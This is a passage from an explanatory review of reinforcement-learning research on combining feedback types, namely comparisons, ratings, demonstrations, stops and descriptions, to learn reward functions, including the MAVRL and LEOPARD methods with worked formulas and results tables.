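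Choosing informative queries may matter more than choosing a feedback type. Larian and colleagues also developed an algorithm that selects informative environments and queries. With its selections, agents trained on any one of the four feedback types performed optimally in grid-world layouts they had never seen, but with the same number of random queries, they fell short for every type. In a second set of environments, with lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops because two random routes seldom differ in whether they touch the lava. The 2025 datasets were fixed in advance, so the comparisons could not be chosen to help the reward models most.

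### Real people

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. The experiment cannot test this, or whether people's ratings contain more systematic error than their comparisons, because software generates every type of feedback from the same ground-truth reward. The experiment measures what a learning algorithm can do with each type once it has that feedback.

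Descriptions are likely to become less useful than the other feedback types when real people provide them. In the form the software uses, a person would have to score a list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, averaged over a cluster of states. The average might not match anything the robot did. If the robot leaned left in some states and right in others, the average would be upright. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice, and point to work by Zhang and colleagues in which people judge clusters of states using a visual display.

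People may also rate behaviour against their expectations and not by its total reward. A robot that starts a segment half-fallen will earn little however well it recovers, so the software gives it a low rating, whereas a human observer might be impressed. The researchers explored an alternative that takes the starting point into account:

gap = V(start) − [discounted rewards in the segment + γᴴ·V(end)]

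V is the return an expert would expect from a state onwards, and H is the number of steps in the segment. Suppose an expert would expect a return of 40 from the half-fallen position. If the robot earns 15 during the segment and ends where the expert could expect another 25 after discounting, the gap is zero, so the robot did as well as the expert would have. In the MuJoCo environments, ordering segments by this gap gave nearly the same result as ordering them by return, and the main experiment uses returns. The researchers expect the gap to be more useful where rewards are rare, as in many Atari games, because most short segments there contain no reward.

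Metz and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be that the feedback types differ in quality. Ratings, comparisons and both kinds of description come directly from the ground-truth reward, but demonstrations and corrections come from experts that may not be optimal. In Walker2d, for example, the four experts' average scores ranged from 3,717 to 5,860. Using the best of four runs from each starting state reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour. The researchers also accept that their random errors are too simple and may underestimate mistakes such as misclicks and misunderstandings, which can reverse even an obvious preference. They propose measuring the errors people make with each type of feedback and fitting the simulation to those measurements.

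## Combining feedback types: averaging in 2025 and joint inference in 2026

Descriptions produced the best agents in most environments and demonstrations did in Swimmer, so a system that learned from both might do well everywhere. At the end of their 2025 experiment, Metz and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea by combining the predictions of their six reward models into a single reward for the agent.

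### Averaging separate models

The six models produce numbers on different scales. One trained on ratings might predict about 0.1 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.04, while one trained on comparisons predicts about 3, with a standard deviation of 2. The software therefore standardises each prediction by subtracting the model's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. A prediction of 0.14 from the first model becomes 1.0, and a prediction of 2 from the second becomes −0.5. In the plain version, the agent receives the average of the two, 0.25.

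The other version gives more weight to models that are more certain. Each reward model is itself an ensemble of four overlapping networks, and the standard deviation of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. The weight is the inverse of this deviation. If the first model has a deviation of 0.5 and the second a deviation of 2, their weights are 2 and 0.5, and the reward is

(2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5)) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.7

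In HalfCheetah, agents trained on the combined reward performed as well as those trained on the best single feedback type, but in Walker2d they did no better than the average across the single types. Metz and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and suggest the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

The preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, where the researchers also averaged models trained on two, three or four types of feedback, suggest what went wrong. Every pair without corrections trained better agents than either of its members did alone. Corrections were the worst single type in these trials, and leaving them out also improved combinations of three types. But the researchers could identify the worst type only because they had the ground-truth reward to score the agents with. Someone training a household robot would not have that reward, and so would not know which model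 to drop.

Standardising may make a bad model more harmful. If a model has learned almost nothing, its predictions may barely vary, but dividing them by their small standard deviation gives them the same spread as the other models' predictions. Weighting by uncertainty helps only if the model's four networks make different predictions. Because all four learn from the same feedback, they can make the same mistake.

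### One reward behind all the feedback

The group's 2026 method, MAVRL (Multi-feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning), trains one reward model on all the feedback at once. Baur and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. The method assumes that a single hidden reward function guides everything the person does, and it looks for rewards that make all the feedback probable.

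Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, X and Y, and they are equally plausible at first. A person prefers one segment to another, a choice with a probability of 0.8 under X and 0.4 under Y. Later the person stops the robot at a moment when a stop has a probability of 0.1 under X and 0.3 under Y. Multiplying gives 0.08 for X and 0.12 for Y, so Y now has a probability of 0.12 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 60%. This calculation doesn't require choosing a relative weight for stops and comparisons, whereas adding the squared errors of the 2025 models to their Bradley–Terry penalties would require a relative weight for the two terms.

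To use a feedback type in this way, MAVRL needs a likelihood, which is a formula for the probability of that feedback under any given reward. Baur and colleagues supply four likelihoods.

**Comparisons** follow the Bradley–Terry model.

**Demonstrations** are treated as a series of choices, one per step. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the return they could still get by taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. This avoids listing every possible course of behaviour, which reward-rational choice would require.

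**Ratings** depend on the segment's return plus random error. Cutpoints divide the possible values into ranges, one for each rating. If a rating of 3 covers the range from 2 to 4, a segment with a return of 3 has a 46% chance of receiving it, a 27% chance of a lower rating and a 27% chance of a higher one. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 can represent a larger improvement than the step from 2 to 3.

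**Stops** become more likely as the agent's mistakes add up. The cost of a mistake, Δ, is the difference in Q between the best action and the one the agent took. If nobody has stopped the agent before step τ, the probability of a stop at that step is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ × the sum of ρ^(τ−t)·Δ(t) over all steps t up to τ)

Here λ measures how strict the person is, and ρ how much earlier mistakes still count. Suppose the latest mistake has size 2 and the one before it has size 1. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the sum is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the chance of a stop is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. If nobody stops a segment, it is less likely to contain large mistakes. Jeon and colleagues treated the off button as a choice between two paths, while this version also uses the timing of the press.

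### Training the model

A real task has too many candidate rewards to list, so MAVRL uses a neural network that gives a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. Training adjusts the network to increase the sum of the log-probabilities of all the feedback. The training objective also has two other terms. One keeps the predicted rewards close to a standard normal distribution unless the feedback supports a different distribution. The other links the rewards to a second network, which estimates Q.

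The link is necessary because demonstrations and stops depend on Q. Without it, the second network could fit a demonstration perfectly while the reward network learned nothing. The reward for a step should equal Q for that step minus the discounted Q of the best next action. The published formula uses the next action in the data instead, which is correct for an expert but not for an agent that chooses poorly. For example, if an action has a Q of 10 and the best next action is also worth 10, the true reward without discounting is 0. If the agent takes a next action worth 6, the formula pulls the estimate towards 4. This could happen often in the grid worlds that Baur and colleagues used, because the segments for comparisons and ratings came from random behaviour, but the paper does not discuss the problem.

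MAVRL still needs someone to specify how noisy each feedback type is, and this affects the balance between types. Baur and colleagues write in a summary for lay readers that the model "figures out for itself how much each feedback type should count", which is true only once those noise levels are set. In the example with two candidates, an experimenter who believed that the person pressed the button more erratically might use stop probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25 instead of 0.1 and 0.3. The products would then be 0.16 and 0.10, and X would win.

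The noise settings are β for comparisons and demonstrations, the cutpoints for ratings, and λ and ρ for stops. Unlike an arbitrary weight, these settings describe something measurable about people, and Baur and colleagues note that a model could also infer them from data. The researchers also had to choose the strengths of the two extra training terms. They searched for good values separately for each environment and combination of feedback types, though they report that performance was stable over a broad range.

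### Results with all four types

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, and in three small control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In each grid world, the model received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 segments with stop feedback and one demonstration. In LunarLander, it received 32 demonstrations and 256 of each other feedback type.

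The table gives the average ground-truth return over ten runs, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an approximately optimal one scores 100. An agent scores above 100 if it outperforms the approximately optimal one. The last column gives results for training a separate model on each of the four feedback types and averaging them. The researchers did this in four of the environments.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and stops | All four, MAVRL | All four, averaged |
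|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid_cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| grid_sparse | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| grid_trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 84.9 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 | – |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 104.5 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

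MAVRL beat averaging in all four environments, though only narrowly in grid_sparse. Averaging never beat the best single feedback type. Baur and colleagues attribute its failure to differences in scale and shaping (extra rewards for progress, as in the door example) between the separate models. Those differences alone should do little harm, since averaging two rewards that both lead an agent to the door will usually produce one that does too. Missing data is probably a bigger problem. A model trained on one demonstration has no information about most of the grid, but averaging gives its arbitrary values there as much weight as those of a model with plenty of data. In joint training, the other feedback determines the reward on those squares.

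The researchers' maps of the learned rewards support this explanation. In grid_trap, demonstrations produced confident estimates along the expert's path and left most other squares uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but overrated squares that agents often passed through. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops mainly marked places to avoid.

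Combining feedback types did not always help. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in LunarLander, compared with 93.5 for the full set, and were also slightly ahead in Acrobot. The lay summary's claim that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone" is therefore too strong. Demonstrations and stops together beat the full set or came within one point of it in every environment except grid_trap, so a project that could collect those two types might gain little from adding comparisons and ratings.

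The full set also brought the learned reward closer to the ground truth. Its EPIC distance was the lowest of all combinations in grid_cliff (0.481) and grid_trap (0.520), and the second lowest in grid_sparse (0.383). These distances are still substantial, since two uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to check how much accuracy MAVRL loses in exchange for speed. MCMC is a standard method that draws many candidate rewards and keeps those that fit the feedback, but it has to solve the whole task again for each candidate. In the grid worlds, MCMC took about 155 seconds per reward model, while MAVRL took under 5 seconds and achieved comparable or better returns. MCMC was too slow to use in the control tasks.

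### The same amount of feedback

In the main test, the full set contained far more feedback than any single type. In the grid worlds, it had 385 pieces, while comparisons alone had 64. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which every combination had the same total, 64 pieces in most environments and 256 in LunarLander. They used a search algorithm to choose how to divide the total among the types.

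The advantage of using all four types largely disappeared. Together they scored 61.9 in grid_cliff, almost the same as ratings alone (61.6). They scored 52.9 in grid_sparse and 46.3 in grid_trap, while comparisons alone scored 70.0 and 74.5. Nearly every combination scored close to 100 in Acrobot and CartPole, so those tasks could not show a difference. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone again scored slightly higher than all four types together (115.7 to 112.4).

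Some pairs did much better, with the best scoring 99.1 in grid_cliff and 88.2 in grid_sparse, well above any single type. This is the best evidence in the paper that different types complement each other, because the gain cannot come from extra feedback. It also suggests that two well-chosen types are better than four on a fixed budget.

Small differences in these results mean little. In grid_cliff, demonstrations alone scored 45.4 in the equal-budget test but 80.4 in the main test, where the model had only one demonstration. More demonstrations from the same expert should not make the reward worse, so chance or the choice of training settings probably had a large effect. Baur and colleagues warn in the notes to their published code that individual runs can give different results when retrained from scratch.

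In the equal-budget test, the search chose both the training settings and the division of feedback by how well the resulting agents scored on the ground-truth reward. A real project would lack that reward, so its developers would need another way to choose them.

### Changed environments and corrupted feedback

Baur and colleagues also changed the environments after training the reward models, then used the unchanged rewards to train new agents. They made actions more random in two grid worlds, altered the pendulum's proportions in Acrobot, and increased gravity and wind in LunarLander. In the grid worlds and Acrobot, performance fell more slowly with all four types than with single types or behavioural cloning. In LunarLander, it also fell more slowly with all four types than with cloning, but demonstrations alone did better still. Unlike a cloned policy, which repeats actions that suited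 the old conditions, a learned reward can be used to train an agent for the new ones.

In another test, the researchers corrupted the feedback but left the model's noise settings unchanged. For example, they made the simulated person choose almost at random in comparisons while the model was still set up for careful choices. When they corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, agents trained on all four feedback types still scored at least 90 in every grid world. The same corruption did much more damage when the model had only the corrupted type. In grid_sparse, agents trained only on corrupted comparisons scored 20.0, while agents trained on all four types, with the comparisons corrupted, scored 90.0.

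Bad demonstrations did the most harm. They reduced the full set's score to 38.1 in grid_cliff, 50.0 in grid_sparse and 73.0 in grid_trap, even though only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. In grid_cliff and grid_sparse, corrupting all four types at once was no worse.

The noise setting explains why one demonstration can have so much influence. The model used β = 10 for demonstrations, while the corrupted demonstrator behaved as if β were 0.1. At β = 10, an expert choosing between two actions would pick one that is worse by 1 about once in 22,000 times. Treating such a step as a mistake therefore greatly lowers the likelihood of the data, so inference distorts the reward to make the step look sensible. A more cautious β would probably have limited the damage. Calibrating a separate β for each feedback type, as Ghosal and colleagues proposed, is therefore more important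 when a system combines types.

All these corruptions were random or changed how readily the person pressed the stop button, so they did not include a false belief that affects every type of feedback. MAVRL multiplies the likelihoods because it assumes that, given the reward, each piece of feedback is independent. If a person wrongly thinks that leaning forward is bad, their ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stops will all reflect that error. The model will treat them as four independent pieces of evidence and become more confident in the wrong reward.

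### What the 2026 comparison leaves open

MAVRL has not been tested under the conditions in which averaging failed in 2025. Its experiments do not use Walker2d or any other MuJoCo environment, and they omit corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. Descriptions, the strongest type in 2025, would be easy to add in principle because the method accepts any feedback type with a likelihood, but it is unknown whether they would still be useful alongside the other types.

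The feedback is also simulated, using essentially the same formulas that MAVRL uses to interpret it. For example, the simulated person presses the stop button according to the stop formula above. Except in the corruption test, the model therefore starts with a nearly correct description of how the simulated person behaves. Baur and colleagues list real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, as future work. They also don't yet use the model's uncertainty to decide which feedback to request next.

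### LEOPARD: comparisons and ranked demonstrations

An independent group at Cambridge reported similar results with a different method. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which turns all feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks two segments. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a demonstration of what not to do ranks below all of it. If the person has ranked the demonstrations, the method uses that order too.

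LEOPARD calculates the probability that each item in a ranking is chosen over everything below it, using the same exponential formula as reward-rational choice. Suppose two demonstrations have returns of 3 and 2, and two attempts by the agent have returns of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better demonstration is chosen over the other three items with probability 0.64, and the second demonstration is chosen over the two attempts with probability 0.67. The probability of the whole ranking is their product, 0.43. The attempts add no further factor because nobody has ranked them against each other. Since the method uses only recorded behaviour, it does not have to consider every possible course of action.

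Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in HalfCheetah, Ant, LunarLander and a grid world called Cliff Walking, also with simulated feedback. They compared it with the usual practice of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons. LEOPARD did far better in all four environments when given both types of feedback. In HalfCheetah, it reached a return of 5,650, against 1,540 for the best version of the two-stage method. Like the failure of averaging in the MAVRL experiments, this suggests that how a system combines feedback matters a great deal.

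Whether to combine types at all was less clear. The researchers kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant by giving a mixture of two types half as much of each. These are the final returns, where higher is better:

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | LunarLander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
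| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Adding comparisons to good demonstrations raised the average return in two environments and lowered it in the other two, though the gain in HalfCheetah is within the margin of error. Using all three kinds of feedback gave a lower average return than good demonstrations alone in every environment, but the difference in Cliff Walking is also too small to be conclusive. The paper's text describes all three together as the best combination in Cliff Walking, but in its table of final scores, good and bad demonstrations score highest, with 883 against 514 for all three.

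Brown and colleagues conclude that combining types is "often beneficial", which fits combining comparisons with good demonstrations better than it fits the full mixture. The budget was fixed, so each added type meant less feedback of the other types, as in MAVRL's equal-budget test. Bad demonstrations were useful in Cliff Walking, where the agent has to learn to avoid the edge, but in HalfCheetah and Ant they replaced more informative feedback.
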